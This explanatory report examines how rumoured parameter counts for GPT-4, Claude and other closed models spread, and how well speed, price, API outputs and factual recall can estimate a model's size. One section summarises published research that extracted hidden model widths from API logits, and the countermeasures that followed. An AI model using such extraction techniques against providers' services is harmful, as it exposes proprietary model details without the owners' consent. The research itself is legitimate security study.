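OpenAI has never published a parameter count for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion comes from a paid newsletter whose writers did not name their sources. Other people have claimed that GPT-4 has one trillion, 10 trillion or 100 trillion parameters, and similar numbers circulate for many later closed models. We can find out who gave the main GPT-4 figures, when they gave them, and how they might have known.

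### The 100 trillion story

The earliest reported size for GPT-4 dates from before the model existed. In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras unveiled a computer for training models of up to 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told the magazine WIRED that he had learned from a conversation with OpenAI that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters and would not appear for several years, according to *OpenAI*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. Feldman had spoken to OpenAI directly, but he was also selling hardware for models of about that size.

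On 11 September 2021, the website Towards Data Science ran a headline stating as fact that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. Others shared the article for more than a year. One example is the 2022 blog post *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters*, which repeats the headline.

That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an online meeting of about 250 people, mostly from the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters with GPT-4. He expected the model to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to need far more computation. The evidence for this denial is also poor, because nobody recorded the meeting and the account comes from one participant's notes. The notes were taken down at Altman's request, and another person complained that they misrepresented what he had said.

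The number was circulating again by January 2023, along with a graphic that showed a small GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Altman called the graphic "complete bullshit" when an interviewer from StrictlyVC brought it up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of it. The Hindu covered the same interview but described the graphic as a comparison of training data, so it reported Altman as denying a slightly different claim.

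### One trillion

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size. The company cited the "competitive environment", according to The Decoder.

Ten days later, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) included the sentence "The latest language model, GPT-4, has 1 trillion parameters." Semafor had spoken to eight people about the quarrel between Musk and Altman, and it credits many details to "people familiar with the matter", but it gives no source for the parameter count. The Decoder nevertheless reported that eight anonymous sources had given Semafor the figure.

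Nothing in Semafor's article shows that any of the eight people gave the number, although Semafor did have good contacts, since it had earlier broken the news of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. On 25 April, *Size Doesn't Matter* (Romero, 2023) introduced the trillion figure with "rumors have it".

### Eight times 220 billion

George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone, gave the first widely reported description of GPT-4's structure on 20 June 2023. He was discussing his AI computer start-up on the Latent Space podcast, in an episode titled *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. Hotz said he knew "some rough numbers on the weights". When a host suggested a trillion parameters, he answered that GPT-4 was "220 billion in each head" and "an eight-way mixture model". He added that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times and that GPT-4 did "16 inferences", a phrase he did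 not explain.

Hotz did not work at OpenAI and did not say who had told him. The hosts asked their audience not to obsess over this part of the conversation because it was "mostly rumor".

He also gave no exact total. He argued that OpenAI had nothing impressive to hide, only eight versions of a model "a little bigger than GPT-3". The next day, Weights & Biases' *AI Expert Speculates on GPT-4 Architecture* multiplied the two numbers and published a total of 1.76 trillion parameters. Rickard's *Mixture of Experts* gave a total of 1.2 trillion based on the same claim.

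Multiplying 220 billion by eight overstates the total if the eight models share parameters, as the experts in Mixtral 8x7B do. Rickard's total of 1.2 trillion would follow if the models had 80 billion parameters in common and 140 billion each of their own. But he presents it as the result of 8 × 220 billion, which is 1.76 trillion, so it may just be an arithmetic mistake.

Two people in the industry seemed to back Hotz. According to *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed* in The Algorithmic Bridge, Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, repeated the claim later that day. Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, had hinted at it the day before. Chintala worked for a competitor and could have heard the same rumour as Hotz. Parakhin may well have known, because Bing was running GPT-4, but he never explicitly confirmed the claim.

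### 1.8 trillion

The most detailed account came on 10 July 2023 from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and AI industries. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", which they did not name. The free part of the article gives GPT-4's size only as more than one trillion parameters, and the exact figures were for subscribers. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports that somebody posted those figures on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin within a day. Most people who quote the figures take them from those copies.

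By the leaked summary, GPT-4 has 120 layers and 16 experts, each with about 111 billion parameters. Roughly another 55 billion, in the attention blocks, process every token. The router chooses two experts per token, so

total = 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1.83 trillion

active = 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion

The summary rounds these to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. The numbers are consistent with each other, but anyone who had the first few could have calculated the rest, so their consistency is weak evidence that they are true. Copies of the summary also misstate the computation per token as 560 trillion operations. The correct figure is 560 billion, at two operations for each of 280 billion parameters.

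In the free part of their article, Patel and Wong argue that GPT-4 must be sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. They calculate that even eight of NVIDIA's H100 processors could not fetch the parameters of a trillion-parameter dense model quickly enough to generate 33 tokens a second, which would suit the fastest readers. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older processors. Patel and Wong assume that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, though, and a much smaller dense model would also have been fast enough.

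Here are the two accounts side by side:

| | Hotz, June 2023 | Patel and Wong, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 16 |
| Parameters per expert | 220 billion | about 111 billion |
| Parameters that every token uses | none mentioned | about 55 billion |
| Total | 1.76 trillion, if the experts have none in common | about 1.83 trillion |
| Active | 220 billion with one expert per token, 440 billion with two | about 280 billion |

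The totals from Hotz and SemiAnalysis differ by only 4%, and The Decoder wrote that the SemiAnalysis report confirmed most of what Hotz and others had already said. But the two accounts describe different structures. Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters, used two at a time, would give GPT-4 almost 60% more active parameters than SemiAnalysis's 16 experts of 111 billion.

Estimates of GPT-4's training compute depend on which parameter count is used. The leaked summary gives about 13 trillion training tokens. With 280 billion active parameters, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. With 440 billion, it gives 3.4 × 10²⁵. Mistakenly using the total of 1.8 trillion parameters gives 1.4 × 10²⁶, nearly four times the Llama figure.

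Altman said in 2021 that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3. Whether he was right also depends on which parameters are counted. By the SemiAnalysis figures, GPT-4 has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 in total but only 1.6 times as many active ones.

### One source or several?

The Hotz and SemiAnalysis accounts may come from the same description of the model. In the SemiAnalysis version, each token uses two experts of 111 billion parameters each, 222 billion in total, and the 16 experts make eight such pairs. Someone who half-remembered this could easily recall eight experts of 220 billion and the number 16, which is what Hotz said. This is a guess, but it would explain why the totals agree so well when the structures differ. If it is right, the agreement is not additional evidence for the total.

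In January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* was already discussing which techniques the model would use, so SemiAnalysis did not simply copy Hotz. Both could still have gotten their information from the same few people.

In March 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that included a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* says that many viewers took this to be GPT-4 and that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the figure. NVIDIA sells processors to OpenAI, so some NVIDIA staff could plausibly know GPT-4's size. But the SemiAnalysis number had already been public for eight months, and NVIDIA could have taken it from the news as a realistic example of a very large model. The slide would count as separate evidence only if NVIDIA said that the model was GPT-4 and that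 the number came from OpenAI.

Semafor's figure of one trillion parameters appeared before the other two figures and may have a separate origin. It is 45% lower than the SemiAnalysis total, so at best it supports the rough scale of the other two.

The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is the best-supported rumour about GPT-4's size, with perhaps one or two real sources behind it. It is reasonable to believe that GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with between one and two trillion total parameters. The number of active parameters is less certain, because the 280 billion figure comes from SemiAnalysis alone.

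### What would count as confirmation

OpenAI could confirm a model's size in a paper, a legal filing or sworn testimony if it named the version and gave both the total and active parameter counts. Releasing the weights would be better, since anyone could then count the parameters. A leaked configuration file would also be enough if outsiders could check that it belonged to the real model.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count. Thompson (2026), who maintains a widely copied table of model sizes, still attributes the widely reported figure to SemiAnalysis.

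Microsoft properly disclosed the size of MAI-Thinking-1 when it announced the model in June 2026: one trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Even so, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called its results impressive for "a 35B model" and compared it with models he runs on his laptop, although its total parameter count is nearly 30 times that size.

### How rumours become citations

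Two research papers with Microsoft authors give sizes for OpenAI's models. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran its models, so readers assumed the numbers were inside information.

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, October 2023) presented a 75-million-parameter model that writes computer code and compared it with much larger models. The paper listed GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. The Decoder, in *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential*, called this a "leak", in quotation marks, and reasoned that OpenAI had presumably distilled and compressed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

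Singh and colleagues withdrew the *CODEFUSION* (2023) preprint four days after posting it. In the withdrawal notice, they call their figure for ChatGPT's size "inappropriately sourced conjecture". They had no direct knowledge of the size and had relied on a single article, which they did not cite. Forbes published that article in February 2023, before GPT-3.5-turbo was available, so it could not have been describing that version. The withdrawal applied only to the preprint, and Microsoft's page for the paper lists a talk on the work at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology.

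Fourteen months later, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well language models find mistakes in medical notes. Three of the seven authors worked at Microsoft. Next to the names of the models they printed approximate sizes:

| Model | Size printed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion |
| o1-preview | 300 billion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion |
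| ChatGPT | 175 billion |
| o1-mini | 100 billion |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion |

Ben Abacha and colleagues wrote that they had taken the model sizes only from public articles and could not vouch for the numbers. Their footnote links to five web pages, including one by Thompson and one from The Algorithmic Bridge, the newsletter that had reported Hotz's claim. Their figure for GPT-4 is the product of Hotz's two numbers.

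Others then repeated the sizes without the warning. In April 2025, Kellogg (2025) posted them as "previously unknown model sizes" from a Microsoft paper, and at least one later commenter took the paper to be a Microsoft leak of GPT-4o's size. But MEDEC gives ChatGPT almost nine times as many parameters as CodeFusion did, so the two papers can't both be accurate leaks about the same model.

The rumours also affected how MEDEC presents its results. Its main table groups the models by size, at 7 to 8 billion, about 100 to 300 billion and about 1.7 trillion parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash is in the middle group, although the paper gives no estimate of its size. The table also appears to show o1-mini beating GPT-4, a model about 17 times larger, at judging whether a note contained an error (69% correct against 66%), but OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

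A small change of wording is sometimes enough to make a guess read as fact. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters and called the number "a guess". The Decoder's article is headlined *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, but its text says that the model "uses around 400 billion parameters". That is more than twice the figure in MEDEC.

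A number can also look more reliable because of where it appears. LMU Munich's website hosts a copy of the leaked GPT-4 figures, titled *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, and a citation to a university would look far more credible than one to Pastebin. But the document is a social-media post with emoji, and it still includes the words "Rumour has it".

Thompson prints estimates in italics to distinguish them from disclosed figures. He explains that an italic "2T" means roughly 1 to 3 trillion parameters. Anyone who copies the number into a spreadsheet or a post is likely to lose both the italics and the range.

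### How to grade a reported size

Four questions help to separate the better claims from the worse ones:

- Who could know? The speaker's own access matters more than the employer's. People who train or serve a model can know its size, while a researcher elsewhere in a partner company may have to look it up in the press.
- Is the number total or active? For a large MoE model, a correct number with the wrong label is badly misleading.
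- Which version does it describe? Developers reuse names. Tunguz, for example, gave GPT-4o the size rumoured for GPT-4, a model released 14 months earlier.
- What does the speaker gain? Cerebras and NVIDIA sell hardware for very large models, SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, and Hotz was promoting a computer for people who wanted to run smaller models themselves. An interest in the answer does not make it false, but it is a reason to want a source.

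Microsoft's figures for MAI-Thinking-1 do well on the first three questions because Microsoft built the model, named it exactly and gave both counts. The company stood to gain from looking efficient, but publishing a false number in a product announcement would have been a serious risk.

SemiAnalysis specifies the type of count and the version of GPT-4 its figures describe, but nobody outside the firm can judge what access its sources had. A writer who needs a size for GPT-4 can reasonably put "reportedly about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, according to SemiAnalysis". Semafor's figure of one trillion is less informative because Semafor gives neither a source nor the type of count.

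### Claude and other recent models

In April 2026 Elon Musk implied that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet has one trillion parameters and the larger Claude Opus five trillion. He gave no source. Musk's AI company competes with Anthropic, and nothing public suggests that he had access to Anthropic's models. His company agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, but that deal became public in May, after his remark. Less than three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil", according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). He may have heard the sizes from engineers who had changed employers, or he may have guessed.

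The remark is also imprecise. At least six models have been called Opus, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.7, and they may differ in size. If five trillion is a total, as quoted sizes for large models usually are, we can't infer from it how many parameters Opus uses for each token.

Musk benefits if people think Claude is huge, because his own models then look efficient. When his company released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, he called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He is a much better source on the size of Grok models, because he can know it directly.

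Thompson lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5 trillion parameters, and Li's study of factual recall estimates 5.3 trillion, both close to the figure Musk implied for Opus. Thompson's estimate may not be independent of Musk's, because he draws on executives' public comments and rumours as well as prices, test scores, available computing capacity and private contacts at the labs. Musk could also have been influenced by estimates like Thompson's, since a figure of 5 trillion has circulated for the earlier Opus 4.5 as well.

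Thompson's one clear success is his estimate of three trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which matched what Musk later disclosed. The two models share a base, so this counts as a single correct estimate. Li's number is a different kind of evidence because it comes from testing the model. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* challenges both that number and Li's figure of 9.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

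Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, is also rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic has not published its size. The rumour has no named source, so we can't judge the source's access or motive, and such a round number could be a guess. Thompson expects his own estimate of the compute behind Mythos to change "once the picture settles". GPT-4 was also rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters before its release, and in January 2023 Altman said of such stories that he had "no idea where it's all coming from".

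## Can a closed model's size be worked out from its speed, price or interface?

A closed model's speed and price, which anyone can measure or look up, allow only rough estimates of its size. Larger models take longer to run and cost more, but many other things also affect speed and price. In 2024, researchers worked out the exact width of several OpenAI models from the data that the service returned, though a model's width does not determine its parameter count.

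### How size limits speed and sets a minimum cost

To produce a token, a processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines the time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives this formula for a dense model on one processor:

time per token = max(N × p / M, 2 × N × b / F)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, M the bytes the processor can read from memory each second, b the number of users it serves at once, and F the operations it can do each second. Each user gets one token per step, so the cost per token is the price of renting the processor for one step, divided by b.

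NVIDIA's H100 processor can read 3.3 terabytes and do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. Erdil assumes a rent of $2 an hour. For Llama 3 8B, the calculation goes as follows:

- At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes.
- Reading 16 gigabytes takes 4.8 milliseconds, so no user can get more than about 206 tokens per second.
- The arithmetic for one user takes only 0.016 milliseconds. The processor can therefore serve about 300 users at the same speed before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.
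- With one user, a million tokens cost $2.69. With 300 users, they cost about one cent.

These are ideal figures. Erdil assumes that in practice processors reach 70% to 75% of them.

For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters. As the server handles more users at once, the number of parameters it must read rises from the active count towards the total.

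Providers can exceed the limit for one processor by splitting a model across several, each of which reads only its share. In April 2024 the fastest provider using NVIDIA processors served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. Processors that share a model have to exchange partial results about four times in every layer, and Erdil estimates a minimum delay of 6.8 microseconds per exchange. Over Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, that adds almost a millisecond per token, so adding processors eventually stops increasing speed.

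Under these limits, the top speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. At their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two.

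Estimating size from speed means using the rule in reverse, which magnifies errors. If a provider doubles a model's speed with a technique an outsider doesn't know about, the outsider's estimate will be a quarter of the true size.

### Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In December 2024 Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used speeds and prices to estimate the sizes of two leading closed models. The figures were for short prompts:

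| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply NVIDIA's H200 processors, at $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. OpenAI would need a model much smaller than GPT-4 to comfortably serve over 100 tokens per second. Erdil judged that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total, depending on OpenAI's profit margin. He warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. The Decoder left out this warning when it reported the estimate.

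The estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends more on judgement. A very well optimized service might have been able to run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed of 60 tokens per second and price of $15 per million tokens without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a substantial profit, which would require a model considerably smaller than GPT-4. He also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down with prompts of 100,000 tokens.

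As a rough check, the square-root rule gives 57 to 128 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 356 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens per second as the baseline. These are the sizes of dense models that would run at the same speed, so they could be far from the total parameter counts if the two are MoE models.

### What can make a model look larger or smaller

A provider can change a model's speed and price in many ways without changing its size. One of the most effective is drafting, also called speculative decoding. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. The large model then has to read its parameters only once for several tokens. Most of the numbers in this table are Erdil's calculations:

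| Factor | Example | How the model looks to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| High profit margin | The provider charges several times its costs | Larger, judging by price |
| Larger batches | Going from 1 user to 300 cuts the cost per token 300-fold in the example above | Smaller by price; larger by speed if the batch is big enough to slow each user |
| Lower number precision | Going from 16 bits to 4 speeds up Llama 3 70B from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts its cost from $0.70 to $0.23 | Smaller |
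| Drafting | Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens per second at about the same cost | Smaller |
| Newer chips | Each NVIDIA generation adds about 25% to speed at the same cost | Smaller |
| Long prompts | With 100,000 tokens of text, reading stored attention data adds at least $6.06 per million tokens for Mistral Large 2 | Larger |
| Sparsity | DeepSeek-V3 runs slightly faster than Llama 3 70B | Much smaller than its total |

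A high profit margin makes a model look larger, which can hide the effects of cost-saving techniques, but an outsider has no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. Selling at a loss would make a model look smaller.

Sparsity is the most serious problem for anyone who wants a total parameter count. Erdil calculated efficient ways to serve several models on H100 processors, all with drafting:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
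|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4, as SemiAnalysis described it | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 61 | $4.53 |

GPT-4 uses 16-bit parameters, and the other models use 8-bit parameters. DeepSeek-V3 runs as fast as a dense model slightly smaller than Llama 3 70B but costs nearly as much to run as Llama 3.1 405B. An outsider would not infer from either comparison that it has 671 billion parameters.

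This matters for Erdil's GPT-4o estimate, which was based on scaled-down versions of GPT-4. SemiAnalysis described GPT-4 as having 16 large experts, while DeepSeek-V3 is much sparser. DeepSeek-V3's calculated speed falls within GPT-4o's range, and it costs far less to run than the $10 that OpenAI charged. GPT-4o could therefore have had as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, more than three times Erdil's estimate, and still have been fast and profitable. The factor-of-two margin of error is probably too narrow unless we know how sparse GPT-4o is.

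### A test on Llama 3 70B

Llama 3 70B is a good test case because its size is public and several companies serve it. In April 2024, Fireworks offered it at about 150 tokens per second for $0.90 per million tokens, and Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for $0.20 per million. Suppose an outsider knew only the smaller model's size.

The square-root rule would give 57 billion parameters, which is 19% too low. Price would be a worse guide. The larger model cost 4.5 times as much as the smaller one, so assuming that price is proportional to size would give 36 billion, about half the true figure.

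The estimate from speed also depends on the provider. Groq, which designs its own chips, was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on NVIDIA processors. At 300 to 450 tokens per second, the same rule would put Llama 3 70B at 6 to 14 billion parameters.

Even Erdil's detailed calculation couldn't at first explain how the leading provider served this model so fast at its price. Assuming that the parameters were rounded to 8 bits was not enough, and his results matched the provider's speed and price only once he assumed drafting or a similar technique. If he had not known the model's size, he could have concluded that it had fewer than 70 billion parameters.

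Providers may also alter the model itself. Li cites a test in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match those from Meta's original parameters. Outsiders can usually measure a closed model only through the developer's own service, and they cannot check whether the model has been altered.

### Estimates from price alone

A simpler approach is to skip the engineering and look for a statistical link between price and size. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, used data from April 2026 on models with published sizes. Parameter count and input price had a correlation of 0.45 overall, rising from 0.38 for models from 2024 to 0.80 for those from 2026. They fitted a power law for each year and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models:

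| Model | Price per million input tokens | Estimated parameters | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 17 trillion | 5 to 54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
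| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 144,560 trillion | 20,000 to 1,030,000 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues say that the last estimate is probably inaccurate, because no other model was so expensive. They present the rest as plausible orders of magnitude, but some of these are hard to believe too. Their estimate for GPT-5.2 is more than six times their estimate for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.2 was cheaper, because the two models fall under formulas for different years. Their estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about nine times the roughly 5 trillion parameters that both Thompson and Li give, and even the bottom of its range is nearly three times that figure.

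One reason is that the estimated size changes sharply with price. Premoli and colleagues fitted price as a function of size and then reversed the formula. Judging by the table, doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by about four under the 2026 formula and by about eight under the 2025 one. Reversing a fit exaggerates differences when the data are scattered. If the 2026 formula had been fitted to predict size from price, doubling the price would only slightly more than double the estimate.

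Models with published sizes are also a poor basis for estimating a closed model's size from its price. Any company can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition keeps prices near cost. Only the developer and its partners can sell a closed model, and they can charge much more. A formula fitted to open-weight prices will overestimate the size of a closed model sold at a higher markup.

A model's price can also depend on the length of the prompt. OpenAI doubles the input price of its GPT-5.6 models when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. The 2026 formula would therefore give a size estimate for a GPT-5.6 model four times as large from its long-prompt price as from its short-prompt price.

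### What the interface revealed

A model's output can also contain more direct evidence of its dimensions. The last layer turns a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens but a width of only a few thousand. Every score is a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers, so the scores can vary in only that many independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can find the width by counting these ways.

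Until 2024 some services returned enough information to reconstruct the scores, as two teams discovered independently. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found the widths of three older OpenAI models: 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They also recovered the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800 in fees. OpenAI confirmed all five figures but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5-turbo.

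In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a version of GPT-3.5-turbo and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the measurement too high. The first reason is weak, since neither GPT-3's width of 12,288 nor babbage-002's 1,536 is a power of two.

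Width alone does not determine the parameter count, because a model can have any number of layers and experts. Mistral 7B has 7.2 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion, although both have a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo had about that many active parameters and possibly many more in total.

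A known width can still rule out some claims about size. By the formula in the first section, a dense model has about 12 × width² parameters per layer. Even at a width of 4,650, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, the figure MEDEC printed for ChatGPT, would need about 670 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. The version of ChatGPT that Finlayson and colleagues tested was therefore almost certainly not a dense model of that size. A dense model with 20 billion parameters, the figure in the withdrawn CodeFusion paper, would need 77 to 99 layers, which is unusually deep for such a narrow model but possible.

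### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial services now give the probability of only the token the model produced, and no longer let users adjust the scores of other tokens. Providers could also mislead outsiders on purpose. Carlini and colleagues showed that adding meaningless numbers to the last layer can make a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

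Ellis and colleagues could still estimate a model's size under the newer restrictions by combining the remaining probabilities with the time the model takes to begin its answer. In tests on 32 open-weight models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average, or 9% for MoE models, and were exactly right for four of the 32. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and parameter count were each off by about 53% on average.

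That accuracy would be useful for closed models, but the method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At the $10 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output, 200 billion would cost $2 million. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues found a model's exact width for a few hundred dollars.

Timing a commercial service is also difficult, because the delay includes queues and network traffic, and because models process long prompts differently. In 2026 Epoch AI measured how much longer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 take to begin an answer when the prompt grows by 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the extra delay was 0.14 seconds for Sol and 0.22 for Opus. At a million tokens, it was 0.32 seconds for Sol and still 0.22 for Opus. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the design of the attention blocks and does not estimate either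 model's size. If a longer delay were taken as a sign of more parameters, Opus would seem larger at 100,000 tokens and Sol would seem larger at a million.

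## Can a closed model's size be worked out from what it knows?

A model's answers to questions about obscure facts give a rough estimate of its size, usually within a factor of three for models whose size is public. This works because larger models remember more, and no model can work out an arbitrary fact it never memorised. The best-known estimate made this way, published in April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two other researchers found serious problems with the calculation, and its author has since halved the estimate.

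### How much a parameter can store

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If a town could have been founded in any of 200 years, naming the right one takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits.

Two teams have measured how many bits a model can store per parameter, and Benjamin and Lawrence cite both results. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They picked each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they knew how much information the text contained. Dense models stored about 2 bits per parameter and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models about 1.4. Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures a model stored about half as much.

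Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They increased the amount of text until the models stopped memorising more, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is probably higher than the one for models trained on biographies because those models must use some of their capacity to learn how the sentences work.

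At 2 bits per parameter, a dense model with 70 billion parameters can hold at most 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes. If an outsider could measure in bits everything a closed model knew, dividing the total by the bits per parameter would give the model's minimum parameter count. However, nobody can ask enough questions to measure it all, and assuming 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 2 would lower the estimate by 44%.

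Facts are still a better guide to size than skills. The rule for adding two numbers is short and works for numbers that weren't in the training data, so better training can fit more arithmetic into the same parameters. But a model can't work out when Eliot, Maine, was founded from the founding dates of other towns, so it has to store that date separately, however good its training.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

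Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested models on a sample of facts and compared their scores with their sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, and 557 came from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model that gets only the field right receives half a point, which limits the reward for guessing. The other 97 questions were written by hand or came from earlier versions of the test.

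Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by giving them to six models of increasing ability. The first has 0.5 billion parameters, and the last two are Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. Each question went into the tier of the first model that answered it correctly, or into tier 7 if none did. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not.

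The table gives a question from each tier and the scores of three models:

| Tier | Example | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 61% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | Peter Druschel's field of computer science | 36% | 89% | 96% |
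| 5 | The year Eliot, Maine, was founded | 12% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | Jeffrey Helt's field of computer science | 2% | 23% | 67% |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | | 43.8% | 68.8% | 82.6% |

The first two tiers hardly separate these models. Tiers 3 to 5 separate the small model from the large ones, and tier 6 separates GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek-V3.

### From a score to a size

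These scores come from a revised version of the study that Li released by July 2026. In that version, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N for total parameters in billions, the line is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

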